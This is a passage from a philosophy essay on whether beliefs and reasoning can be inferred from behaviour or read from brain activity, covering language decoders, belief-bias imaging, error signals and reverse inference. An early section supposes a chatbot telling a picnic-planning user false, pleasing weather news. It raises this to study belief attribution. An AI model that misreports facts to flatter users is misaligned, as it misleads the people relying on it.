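The second half of this argument is Davidson's holism, which is plausible for people. One objection to the first half is that it ignores how the conduct comes about. Block's machine would also seem to answer questions, and in ordinary speech so does a bank's automated telephone line. If "answer" applies literally to the telephone line, answering does not require beliefs, and we cannot infer that a system has beliefs from the fact that it answers. If answering does require beliefs, we need some reason to think a system has them before we can say it literally answers.

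Cappelen and Dever could reply that a telephone line does very little, whereas ChatGPT's behaviour is rich enough to call for a whole system of beliefs and desires. We also ascribe thoughts to one another without examining anyone's brain. But we already know that other people are human beings like us, and that fact is central to Lewis's later account. Language models are a new kind of thing. They have also learned from enormous amounts of text by people who had beliefs, so we would expect them to write as believers do whether or not they have any beliefs themselves. Their fluency is therefore weaker evidence of belief than the same words would be from a person. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect assumptions based on human beings, though it agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical theories contain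 such assumptions too.

An interpretationist has a further reason for caution that does not depend on looking inside the model. Millière and Buckner report the concern that models' answers vary too much with the wording of a question for them to have stable beliefs. Suppose a chatbot with access to a weather service tells one user that it is raining in Oslo, and tells another, who has mentioned planning a picnic there, that it is dry. Someone who read only the first conversation might credit the chatbot with a belief about Oslo's weather, but someone who read both would have to consider whether it believes that it is raining and wants to please the second user, or has no settled belief about the weather. To find out, she could mention the picnic and then give the chatbot a task in which only the true weather matters, much as we might watch what Ada does with the washing. She could also look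 for a state inside the network that stays the same while the answers change, as David Chalmers recommends in his programme for finding attitudes in networks.

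## Decoding what someone is thinking from brain activity

Wittgenstein thought that if Ada's conduct doesn't show whether she believes it is raining, a scan of her brain might not show it either. In remarks he dictated in 1947, published in *Zettel* (1967, §§608–611), he wrote that no supposition seemed more natural to him than that thinking has no corresponding process in the brain, "so that it would be impossible to read off thought-processes from brain-processes". He granted that when someone talks or writes, impulses leave the brain in an order that matches the words. But he asked why anyone should expect to find that order deeper in the brain, when it might arise, so to speak, out of chaos.

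### A seed with no plan inside

Wittgenstein explained the idea by comparing it to seeds. Each seed produces the same kind of plant as the one it came from. If nothing in a seed corresponded to the plant, a rose seed and a poppy seed might be exactly alike inside, and a botanist could predict what each would become only by finding out which kind of plant it came from.

This is stranger than externalism. Swampman behaves as Davidson does, despite their different pasts, because their bodies are alike. The two seeds are also alike, yet they grow differently, so their past affects what happens next without leaving a trace. Wittgenstein accepted this consequence for memory. He asked why, when a man recognises someone he met years ago, the first meeting must have left a trace in his nervous system, and added that if the lack of a trace upsets our concepts of causality, it is time they were upset.

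In section 612 Wittgenstein imagined a man who can recite a text only if he scribbles on paper while he hears it and later looks over the scribbles. The scribbles are not writing, and no rule connects them with the words, but if someone rubs out part of them, the man falters. He needs the scribbles even though they do not contain the text, and Wittgenstein asked why the nervous system should contain it either.

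Commentators disagree about what Wittgenstein was doing in these remarks. Klagge, in *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*, points out that Wittgenstein cut them out of a typescript to keep for later use, so they were not a passing thought. Klagge interprets them through Wittgenstein's views on causality. In section 613, for example, Wittgenstein asks why a law of nature should not connect the first and last states of a system while leaving out the state in between. *The 'Prejudice in favour of Psychophysical Parallelism'*, a 1973 lecture, reads him as attacking the assumption that something must link a past experience to the memory of it. People who make this assumption and find no suitable process in the body are tempted to invent a ghostly one.

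McDonough (2004), in *Wittgenstein, German Organicism, Chaos, and the Center of Life*, reads section 608 as stating a positive doctrine that the order in thought and language emerges in living things and cannot be explained by their mechanical structure. He also disputes the common view that Wittgenstein meant the centre of the nervous system by "the centre". On that view, the passage seems to suggest that the brain might turn out to be oatmeal, as Colin McGinn put it.

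Wittgenstein's wording mostly supports a weaker reading, that thought *might* lack a counterpart in the brain. If so, observation can count against it, as it did for seeds. Seeds contain DNA, and a laboratory can use it to tell a rose from a poppy. But the laboratory does this by comparing the DNA with samples from plants that botanists have already identified, so it uses outside information. (In principle, someone might calculate the plant's shape from the seed's chemistry alone. The comparison with thought may break down here, because a shape is a physical property.)

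### When a pupil begins to read

In sections 156 to 158 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considered a simpler activity, reading, by which he meant saying aloud what is on a page, whether or not one understands it. He imagined a teacher who trains people as reading machines. A beginner mostly makes random noises when he sees a written word, but once he happens to make the right one. A bystander says that he is reading, and the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil then keeps getting words right, until the teacher says that he can now read. Wittgenstein thought it made no sense to ask whether the pupil had read that first correct word unless we laid down a rule, for instance that the first word a pupil reads is the first of fifty that he gets right in a row.

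Wittgenstein also considered the obvious reply that we might be unsure only because we know too little about the brain. On that view, if we could see the connections that training sets up, we could look inside the pupil and say, "Now he has read this word." Wittgenstein asked how we know that there must be such a connection. If nobody has observed it, he suggested, we insist on it because we find that form of explanation convincing.

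He was right that neuroscientists would have to start from behaviour. To find the brain connection for reading, they would first have to compare pupils who can read with pupils who cannot, and they would use behaviour to tell the two groups apart. But once they had found a reliable connection, they could use it to settle cases that behaviour leaves open, just as people first judged heat by touch and later used thermometers to correct those judgments. If the connection was already in place when the pupil said his first correct word, the teacher would have a reason to take back her claim that he got it right by accident.

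### Do brains think, or do people?

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who draw heavily on Wittgenstein, argued in 2003 that it is a mistake to say that brains think. In their view, people think, and they need brains to do it. In *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, Nachev and Hacker (2010) compare the brain with an aeroplane's engines, which the aeroplane needs in order to fly but which do not themselves fly. They add that nobody can discuss a psychological state, let alone study it scientifically, unless it has some link to something observable. Behaviour other than speech can provide that link, as when a gagged man signals pain with his hands.

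*Does Thought Happen In The Brain?* replies with an example. Someone asks you to add 227 and 159, and you close your eyes, work it out and say 386. Everything that made a difference between the question and the answer happened in your body, mostly in your brain, so Wenzel concludes that the thought happened there too. But he thinks a neuroscientist could read the thought from your brain only with a manual for translating brain activity into words and knowledge of how people use the concepts involved. He compares this with a car in a world without gravity, where the inhabitants could examine every part without discovering what the car was for.

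In 2022 Wenzel argued against Wittgenstein that thought can be read off from the brain, given enough technology, enough data and an understanding of how the person interacts with her environment. The last condition requires information from outside the brain, so in the terms used here he was defending recovery with outside information. Bennett and Hacker can accept much of this, because inferring a person's thoughts from her brain doesn't show that the brain itself thinks, just as learning about a flight from the engines' instruments, together with the aeroplane's weight and the wind, doesn't show that the engines fly.

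Fallon, in *Good News from Neurology*, explains why brain recordings alone would not be enough to tell what someone is thinking. He imagines a device that records all the activity in a Londoner's brain from birth. Whenever a red bus bears down on her, she is in brain state X, and then in state Y as she steps aside. The recordings would show that X tends to precede Y, but not that X has anything to do with buses. A second device that recorded the traffic could supply that link, and scientists build decoders in roughly this way.

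### Record, label, train, test

To build a decoder, researchers record a person's brain activity during many known events and label each recording with its event. A training procedure then searches for a formula that predicts the labels from the recordings. The researchers test the formula on recordings not used in training, because a formula that had only memorised the training examples would still score perfectly on those examples.

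Suppose a scanner measures activity at two spots in someone's brain. When she looks at dogs, the readings are 3 and 1, then 4 and 1. When she looks at houses, they are 1 and 3, then 1 and 4. A simple decoder can separate the two by subtracting the second reading from the first and labelling a positive result "dog" and a negative one "house". A new recording of 5 and 2 gives 3, so it is labelled "dog".

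If an assistant had swapped the two labels throughout, training would have produced the opposite formula. The decoder would still divide the recordings into the same two groups, but it would label the dog recordings "house" and the house recordings "dog". No one could detect the mistake from the readings alone, just as no one could tell from the inside of Shagrir's gate where to draw the line between 0 and 1.

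Real decoders combine thousands of readings. A common kind multiplies each reading *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results to predict a number *y*. Training chooses the weights that minimise

sum of (*y* - predicted *y*)² + λ × sum of *w*²

The first part measures the errors on the training examples. The second part penalizes large weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the data, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. When the label is a sentence, researchers first use a language model to turn it into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. The decoder then predicts all of these numbers.

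### Stories heard in a scanner

In *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), the US National Institutes of Health describes the best-known decoder of continuous language, a 2023 system that it funded. Three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. The researchers built a separate decoder for each person and tested it on new stories. When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet".

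Most of the output matched the original less closely than this. The supplement to Tang, LeBel and colleagues' *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023) prints a long stretch of one story beside the text decoded from each participant. At one point a crying stranger asks the storyteller for a cigarette. In one decoded version someone offers a beer, in another a woman asks for money, and in the third the narrator asks her for money. Andy Matuschak's notes on the study give a word error rate of 92 to 94%, which is the number of words one would have to change, add or remove to correct the text, as a share of the words in the original. He calls the figure misleading because the decoder is meant to recover the gist.

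The decoder recovered some of the gist, well above chance. When participants imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could also identify the story from the decoder's output. When the same people watched silent films, the decoders produced rough descriptions of the events. But a decoder trained on one person did not work on another, and participants could stop their own decoder from working by naming animals in their heads while they listened.

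The text's fluency came from a language model. Blood flow changes slowly, so one scan reflects many words. Tang and colleagues therefore used the model to propose likely continuations, and kept those whose predicted brain response best matched the recording. Because the sentences are well formed, readers can easily mistake detail supplied by the language model for detail in the brain recording.

### Captions for remembered videos

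Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, tried to separate the two contributions. He scanned six native Japanese speakers while they watched short videos. Other people had written 20 captions for each video, and a decoder like the simple one above learned to predict from the scans the numbers that a language model assigned to those captions. For a new video, the procedure started from a meaningless placeholder and changed a few words at a time over a hundred rounds, keeping the versions whose numbers were closest to those decoded from the brain.

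To measure accuracy, Horikawa checked whether each description fitted the right video better than 99 others. It did about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Participants also recalled videos after reading a verbal cue, and accuracy for the best participant reached nearly 40%. Leaving out the brain's language areas made little difference to accuracy for viewed videos. The descriptions were in English, which was not any participant's first language, so the decoder was not simply picking up sentences that people were saying to themselves.

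Horikawa also tested whether the descriptions captured who did what to whom. Shuffling the words in a description made it match the decoded numbers less well, which suggests that the recordings carried some information about relations as well as objects. But when he trained decoders on captions with shuffled words, they produced jumbled descriptions that still contained appropriate words, so the captions affected the form of the output as well as its vocabulary. He warns that his method may also favour typical scenes, since he did not test it on unusual ones such as a man biting a dog. He regards the text as a translation shaped by the experiment rather than a pure readout of the brain.

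### Sentences spoken silently

Electrodes in the brain give much sharper recordings. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, which controls movement. All four had severely impaired speech or none, because of a stroke or motor neurone disease. Three of them silently said sentences shown on a screen while a computer decoded the words in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of the three also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%.

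Some thoughts that participants had not been asked to put into words could also be decoded. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. When one participant had to remember a row of three arrows, her recordings showed which way they pointed. They did not show the direction of a single arrow, which she probably did not need to name to herself.

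Kunz and colleagues then gave people open-ended prompts, such as thinking of a favourite quotation from a film. The decoder detected more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The researchers did not publish this output because they could not tell how well it matched what the participants had been thinking.

Even an accurate transcript of inner speech is not enough to show what someone is thinking. These decoders recover speech sounds and use a language model to assemble them into words. If the man in Searle's room learned to pronounce a Chinese sentence without understanding it and repeated it silently, a similar decoder for Chinese could presumably transcribe it. The participants also did not need to believe the sentences on the screen, just as Tom did not come to believe the sentence that Dennett's surgeon wrote into his brain.

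### Results from 2026

Decoding without surgery improved in 2026, most clearly for typing. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. With magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, their system got 29% of characters wrong on average, ranging from 18% for the best participant to 47% for the worst. With electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, the error rate was 65%. Dolan, in *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery*, reports that the volunteers were skilled touch typists and that in 2021 an implant had already decoded a paralysed man's attempts at handwriting with an error rate below 6%.

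Typing is a movement, so a decoder can use the commands the brain sends to the fingers. Wittgenstein had already granted that these commands correspond to the words. Silent reading is a better test of his supposition. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Jain (2026) recorded one person for about 49 hours while about 240,000 words appeared briefly, one at a time. Her decoder identified words, including fairly rare ones, better than chance, and it kept improving as she added data. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) had found the same kind of improvement across 723 people who read or listened.

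*Čtení myšlenek*, an October 2026 blog post by Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, reports a study of nine patients undergoing surgery for brain tumours. Using electrodes on the surface of the brain, a model identified which syllable a patient was imagining 80.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. The guessing rate corresponds to a choice among six options, a much narrower task than decoding an open-ended thought. According to *Semantic Alignment of EEG and Text* (2026), it is an open question how reliably meaning can be recovered from scalp recordings (EEG) of imagined speech. *Brain-CLIPLM*, another system for EEG, tries to decode only keywords, from which a language model builds the sentence. Its control tests suggest that the keywords carry some sentence-specific information that the language model could not have guessed.

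More data may not solve the hardest part of the problem because, as Jain points out, nobody can collect recordings paired with a person's spontaneous inner monologue. Researchers know what someone is hearing because they chose the story, but they have to ask what the person was privately thinking. A report given afterwards is hard to check or to match to the right moment in the recording.

### Answering by imagining tennis

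Some brain-damaged patients appear to be awake but make no voluntary movements. Nachev and Hacker describe how, in 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers while they imagined playing tennis and while they imagined exploring their homes. The two tasks produced different patterns of brain activity. The researchers then gave the same instructions to one such patient and found that her patterns closely matched those of the volunteers.

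Owen's team later used this to let patients answer questions. Fallon describes Scott Routley, who had seemed unaware of his surroundings since a car crash. The doctors told him to imagine tennis for "no" and walking around his house for "yes". When Owen asked if he was in pain, the scan matched earlier scans of him imagining tennis.

Newspapers reported that Routley had said he was not in pain. The scanner showed which of two things he was imagining, and the doctors had told him which one meant "yes" and which meant "no". It did not detect the thought "I am not in pain" in his brain. If the doctors had assigned tennis to "yes", the same activity would have meant that he *was* in pain. A scientist who had the scan but not the instruction could not have told which answer he had given.

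Nachev and Hacker doubt that such scans show hidden consciousness. They argue that the same brain activity can accompany different mental activities, or perhaps none. A match with healthy volunteers is good evidence only when we already know that the person is doing one of a few things we have studied, and we don't know this about an unresponsive patient. Their caution seems right for a single match between patterns, but answers to questions provide more evidence. In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues reported that one patient had used the code to answer five of six factual questions about his life correctly, and had given no clear response to the sixth. Random guessing would get five such questions right once in 32 tries. The patient's answers are hard to explain unless he understood the questions, though they don't show what his experience was like.

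### Information the brain may not use

In a 2019 paper, Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argued against what they called the decoder's dictum, that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argued that the brain may not use the information a decoder picks up. Similarly, a thief with a microphone can sometimes work out what someone is typing from the clicks of the keys, even though the computer makes no use of the clicks.

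They object that a decoder can use any difference in the recordings that correlates with the labels, even though the brain may be unable to use that difference or have no use for it. Restricting decoders to simple weighted sums, in the hope that neurons could compute them too, does not solve this problem, because neurons may not actually use the information even if they could. Jonas and Kording found a similar problem in the microprocessor they studied, where some transistors tracked the brightness of a pixel without helping to produce it.

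Neuroscientists can look for evidence that the brain uses the information they decode. In 2007 Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher asked people in a scanner to sort briefly shown shapes into categories. The categories could be decoded both from early visual areas and from a later area that responds to objects, but the information was clearer for correct answers than for mistakes only in the later area. This suggests that the later area guided the answers. Changing the activity and watching what the person then does would be a stronger test.

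A complicated decoder that receives only "dog" and "ball" from the brain can still output "a dog is chasing a ball", because it has learned what usually happens with dogs and balls. Horikawa used simple weighted sums partly to avoid crediting the brain with structure that the decoder had added. This helps, but even a simple formula can pick up information that the brain doesn't use.

Something can also be used without being decodable. The man in Wittgenstein's example cannot recite without his scribbles, and he recites worse if they are damaged, but no decoder could learn to translate them if they follow no rule.

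### What the labels supply

The researchers got their labels in different ways.

| Experiment | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | The words of the stories played in the scanner |
| Horikawa | Captions that other people wrote for the videos |
| Kunz and colleagues | Sentences on a screen that participants tried to say aloud or said silently |
| Levy and colleagues | The text that volunteers typed |
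| Jain | The words flashed up on the screen |
| Owen and colleagues | The instruction to imagine tennis or a house |

The results therefore strongly support the claim that observers can recover some thoughts using outside information. The support is strongest when people attend to something the researchers chose or silently say a sentence the researchers gave them, and it is weak for thoughts that wander freely.

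A decoder might not need labels from the person it is reading. *MindAlign* (2026), a survey of recent systems, lists some that work across people, though most still need training on each individual. A system that worked on strangers would seriously threaten privacy, but it would still rely on labels that came from someone. A bolder approach would use no paired examples and instead match the pattern of similarities among brain states with the pattern of similarities among meanings, such as those of colour words. That would still require a map of meanings from outside the brain, and one pattern can fit more than one subject matter, as in the case of the two models on Earth and Twin Earth. So none of this work shows that anyone can read thoughts directly from brain activity.

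The evidence is more limited on whether physical facts fix thought. Researchers have decoded new stories and videos from brain activity, which counts against Wittgenstein's supposition that nothing in the brain corresponds to thinking, at least for the kinds of thinking they have tested. But decoding needs only a steady correlation between brain activity and thought, so its success does not show that every difference in thought requires a physical difference.

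No experiment in the table was designed to test whether anyone was reasoning correctly, but a decoder of inner speech could help. If Ada and Ben had implants, it might pick up "seven and five, twelve, carry one" from her and only "forty-two" from him. That would be good evidence of how each reached the answer. It might pick up "one and two, four" from Cleo, but a researcher would have to know that one and two make three to see that this was a slip.

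## Brain signals of correct and mistaken reasoning

An observer who could not decode Cleo's thoughts might still detect her mistake if brain activity differs when reasoning goes wrong. Neuroscientists have found several such differences in people judging arguments and in people pressing the wrong key, but in every experiment someone had to decide which answers were right before comparing the recordings.

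### Arguments with unbelievable conclusions

People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion and reject it if they don't, whether or not the conclusion follows. Psychologists call this belief bias. *Explaining modulation of reasoning by belief* (Goel and Dolan, 2003) cites an earlier experiment in which people accepted a valid argument 96% of the time when it concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes. When an argument of the same form concluded that some cigarettes are not addictive, they accepted it only 46% of the time.

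Goel and Dolan scanned 14 volunteers with fMRI while they judged 120 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about all, some or none of a group. The volunteers pressed a key to show whether they thought each conclusion followed from the premises. Four of the arguments show how validity and belief can agree or conflict.

| Premises | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Is it believable? |
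|---|---|---|---|
| Some children are not Canadians. All children are people. | Some people are not Canadians. | Yes | Yes |
| No harmful substances are natural. All poisons are natural. | No poisons are harmful. | Yes | No |
| All calculators are machines. All computers are calculators. | Some machines are not computers. | No | Yes |
| Some violinists are not mutes. No opera singers are violinists. | Some opera singers are mutes. | No | No |

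Validity and belief conflict in the arguments about poisons and computers. Volunteers judged 64.5% of such arguments correctly, and 83.4% of those where the two agreed. Goel and Dolan compared right and wrong answers to just the conflict arguments. An area low on the right side of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was more active when people answered correctly. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle, was more active when they followed their beliefs and answered wrongly. Goel and Dolan suggested that the right-hand area helps people notice or resist the influence of belief. They also suggested that belief bias may be partly an effect of emotion on reasoning, because other studies link the middle area to emotion.

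They found this difference only by using logic to separate right answers from wrong ones. When they compared all the conflict arguments with all the arguments where validity and belief agreed, without separating the answers, no area differed significantly. Which answers count as right sometimes depends on which logic the experimenter uses. Traditional logic assumes that the groups it mentions have members, so "all A are B" implies "some A are B". Modern logic does not assume this, so the inference is invalid. An experimenter who switched from one logic to the other would have to reclassify some wrong answers as right, even though the scans had not changed.

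The comparison is also ambiguous, because the correct answer to a conflict argument always goes against belief. Extra activity with correct answers could therefore be a sign of good reasoning, or just of answering against belief. The other arguments could help separate the two, because there a person who answers against her beliefs is wrong. Goel and Dolan did check the ventromedial area in this way and found that its response was specific to conflict arguments, so it is not a general sign of error.

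A correct key press also does not show correct reasoning in the strict sense. People who worked out a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get about two-thirds right, half of those by luck. The volunteers' score on conflict arguments was close to that.

### A difference in accuracy or in willingness to say "valid"?

Many later studies consistently found more activity on the right side of the prefrontal cortex for conflict arguments than for other arguments. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*, accept this finding but argue that researchers have misinterpreted it.

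In data they treat as typical, people called 86% of valid arguments and 61% of invalid ones "valid" when the conclusion was believable. When it was unbelievable, the figures were 68% and 32%. Accuracy without conflict is the average of 86% (believable and valid) and 68% (unbelievable and invalid), or 77%. With conflict, it is the average of 68% and 39%, or 53.5%. But people said "valid" to 73.5% of believable conclusions overall and to 50% of unbelievable ones, and these two gaps are the same:

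77 - 53.5 = 73.5 - 50 = 23.5 percentage points.

People judge fewer arguments correctly when an argument's validity conflicts with the believability of its conclusion. If half the arguments with believable conclusions and half those with unbelievable ones are valid, this gap in accuracy must equal the difference in how often people say "valid" to the two kinds. The gap therefore does not show that conflict makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. They may just be readier to say "valid" when they believe the conclusion. Rotello and Heit found a similar gap with abstract arguments that nobody has beliefs about, after experimenters told one group that 85% of the arguments were valid and another group that only 15% were. They suggest that the right prefrontal cortex may help set how much evidence a person needs before saying "valid".

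This criticism applies less directly to Goel and Dolan's main result, which compared right and wrong answers within the conflict arguments. Rotello and Heit report that disrupting the area with magnetic pulses widened the gap between the two kinds of argument, while disrupting the matching area on the left removed the gap. This is better evidence that the area affects people's answers than a scan provides, though it fits both explanations.

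Evidence about the ventromedial area is harder to interpret. *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control*, a meta-analysis, lists Goel and Dolan's study as a comparison of slow with fast thinking, although its key comparison was between right and wrong answers. In *Differential roles of polar orbital prefrontal cortex and parietal lobes*, a study of 92 people with brain damage, those with damage in a nearby part of the prefrontal cortex did worse than healthy people on conflict arguments about emotional topics but better on those about neutral ones. This supports some link between that region, emotion and belief bias, but the damage did not consistently impair reasoning.

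### Noticing a conflict and still getting it wrong

Someone who gives a biased answer may not have noticed a problem with it, or may have noticed but failed to resist the answer. De Neys, Vartanian and Goel (2008), in *Smarter Than We Think*, tried to tell these apart with the "lawyer-engineer" problem. In a typical version, a researcher picks one person at random from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers. Participants read that he enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. Many answer that he is probably an engineer, although there are 199 lawyers for every engineer.

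De Neys and colleagues scanned people as they answered, looking at one brain area thought to detect conflict and another thought to hold back a tempting response. The conflict area was active even when people gave the stereotyped answer, while the other was active only when they avoided it. This suggests that people who answer by stereotype often register that something is wrong. If so, the scans detected something that interviews tend to miss, because people who think aloud about such problems hardly ever mention the numbers of lawyers and engineers.

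The experimenters again had to supply the standard of correctness. The stereotyped answer is a mistake only if the description is less than 199 times as common among engineers as among lawyers. That is surely true of a liking for carpentry, but this judgement rests on knowledge of probability and the two professions, not on brain data.

A sign of conflict also does not show which of the two answers is right. Someone might first think, correctly, that the man must be a lawyer, and then talk herself into "engineer" with a bad calculation, and she would be in conflict too.

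A later brain-imaging study using the same problem, *The Reflective Mind*, found that people's scores on a test of reflective thinking predicted how well they did when the numbers and the stereotype supported different answers. This helps explain who resists the stereotype. It does not test whether people who give in to the stereotype notice the conflict, so the claim that they notice it still depends on what activity in the conflict area means.

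### Logic and the language areas

A decoder of inner speech might detect Ada saying "carry one" to herself, but only if she reasons in words. In *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) tested whether logical inference uses the brain's language areas. They scanned 15 students with no training in logic, using two kinds of argument. The first depended on words such as "if" and "or", as when "If both X and Z then not Y" implies "If Y then either not X or not Z". The second depended on who did what to whom, as when "It was X that Y saw Z take" implies "Z was seen by Y taking X".

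The students judged each argument twice, once for whether the second sentence followed from the first and once for whether either sentence had a grammatical fault. The same answer to the same argument could therefore be correct in the grammar task but mistaken in the logic task, as "nothing wrong here" would be for a grammatical but invalid argument. Monti and colleagues removed every argument that a student had judged wrongly in either task before comparing the scans.

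Compared with judging grammar, judging who did what to whom produced more activity in the classic language areas, including Broca's area in the left frontal lobe. Judging the "if" and "or" arguments produced no such increase there, but it did produce more activity in two other frontal areas. The results were similar when Monti and colleagues analysed valid and invalid arguments separately, so these two areas seem to be involved in assessing an argument whether or not it is valid.

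Other studies had found activity in language areas during deduction. In *Logic, language and the brain*, Monti and Osherson explain the mixed results partly by proposing that people use language only at first, to turn the sentences they read into some non-verbal form.

A more careful test supports them. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, object that the language task in the 2009 study also engaged areas that respond to mental effort in general. They therefore located each person's language areas separately, by comparing reading sentences with reading strings of nonsense words. Twenty-three people then judged arguments of two forms, *modus ponens* and the harder *modus tollens*, which goes from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". The language areas responded strongly to both, as expected during reading, but no more strongly to the harder form.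 Some frontal and parietal areas outside the language network did respond more strongly to it.

Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia, who scored at or near chance on understanding sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". The men had to work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. One solved 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people of similar age. Both men also did well on puzzles made of shapes. Neither judged syllogisms, because these were verbal, so the evidence on pure deduction comes from the scans. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI could miss a brief use of language, and that children may need language to learn to reason.

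If they are right, a complete transcript of Ada's inner speech could leave out much of her reasoning. A scan could show that she was working on a hard inference, but not whether she had got it right.

### A tenth of a second after a mistake

The best-known brain signal of error comes from much simpler tasks. In one, a participant must press a left-hand key if the middle letter in a row is H, and a right-hand key if it is S. If the row is SSHSS, she may press the right-hand key by mistake because of the surrounding S's. When people make such slips, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage over the front and middle of the head within about a tenth of a second of the key press. Researchers call this the error-related negativity (ERN). Many laboratories have found it in many different tasks.

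The signal is usually hard to see after a single mistake because other brain activity hides it. Researchers line up the recordings of many mistakes at the moment of the key press and average them. If the unrelated activity varies randomly by 10 microvolts from trial to trial, averaging 25 trials reduces that variation to 10/√25, or 2 microvolts. But researchers need to know which key presses were wrong before they can choose which recordings to average.

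If the experimenter reversed the instruction, so that H called for the right-hand key and S for the left, pressing the left-hand key for SSHSS would become a mistake, although the letters and the finger movement would be the same. Once the participant had got used to the new rule, we would expect an ERN after that press. If the experimenter changed the rule in the computer but forgot to tell the participant, the computer would record the press as an error. We would expect no ERN, because the participant would have pressed the key they meant to press.

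The signal therefore seems to depend on what the person is trying to do, which can make it informative. *Neural Signals for the Detection of Unintentional Race Bias* describes a task designed to produce racially biased responses on some trials. The ERN was larger after responses that the researchers attributed to race bias than after other responses. This suggests that the participants' brains registered a need for control even as they gave the biased response. Researchers disagree about whether the ERN reflects error detection or a conflict between two responses, so it is unclear whether it shows that the brain registered the response as wrong.

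A signal like this could still help distinguish a slip from a lack of ability. When Cleo forgets to carry, she departs from a method she knows, and an ERN might follow. Smith, who never carries, writes 28 as she intended, so her brain may show nothing unusual. But the same may be true of the cipher clerk, whose 28 is right.

### From an active area to a mental process

Several of these interpretations infer a mental process from activity in a brain area, as when Goel and Dolan suggested that emotion was involved because the ventromedial area was active. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. One of his examples is a study that found more activity in the striatum, an area associated with reward, in mother rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling is more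 rewarding than cocaine.

Reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from brain activity, is not deductively valid. The argument "If a person is using language, Broca's area is active; Broca's area is active; so she is using language" affirms the consequent. The activity can still be evidence of language use, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often the area is active when people are doing something else. Poldrack estimated this from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons by counting how many reported activity in a 20-millimetre cube in or near Broca's area.

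| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Suppose that before looking at a scan we think it equally likely that a task does or does not involve language, which is a prior probability of 0.5. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after we find that the area is active:

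(0.191 × 0.5) ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

Activity in the area therefore raises the probability from 50% to about 69%. The odds rise by a factor of about 2.3, which by a common convention is weak evidence. If we had started at 20%, the same activity would have raised the probability only to about 36%. The factor depends on the size of the area, and is 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube but only 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube.

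By the same counts, Broca's area was not active in 80.9% of language comparisons and 91.5% of the others, so a lack of activity lowers the probability that language is involved only from 50% to 47%. On these figures, finding no extra activity there during logic would hardly count against the use of language. This is why it matters that Kean and colleagues first found areas in each person that responded reliably to sentences. If an area responds whenever someone processes language, its failure to respond more to harder logic is much stronger evidence against the use of language in logic.

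Poldrack warns that the database's categories, such as "language" and "reasoning", are much coarser than the processes psychologists want to identify. He recommends combining scans with evidence from behaviour. For the ventromedial area, an experimenter could check whether people showed other signs of emotion when they gave belief-driven answers. Goel and Dolan note that studies of guessing have also found activity in this area.

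The calculation starts from a table of studies that somebody has already labelled as being about language or not. To estimate how strongly a brain signal indicates bad reasoning, researchers would need a similar table with the bad inferences already labelled.

### What makes an answer wrong

Suppose researchers found a brain signal that had followed every mistake in reasoning they tested and nothing else. If a mathematician's brain produced it whenever she read the twelfth line of a proof, she would have good reason to check that line. But to find out whether the line was wrong, she would have to check whether it followed from the earlier ones. If it did, she would conclude that the signal was less reliable than it had seemed.

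An electrical pulse might produce the same signal just after Ada wrote 42 for 17 + 25. She might feel uneasy and add the numbers again, but 42 would still be right.

Someone could reply that a mistake is a failure to do what one was trying to do, and that a person's aims may be physical states of her brain. This is plausible for slips with H and S, where an observer who knew the participant's aim could identify a mistake from her brain and her finger movement. But the observer would first have to know that a certain brain state was the aim of pressing left for H, which is a claim about the state's content. Smith's case is even harder for this reply to explain, because her answer is wrong even if nothing in her brain registers a failure.

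A brain signal could give a teacher good reason to reconsider whether a pupil had slipped or guessed, but, as Frege would have insisted, the validity of an inference doesn't depend on brain signals.

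## Reading reasoning from the internal states of neural networks

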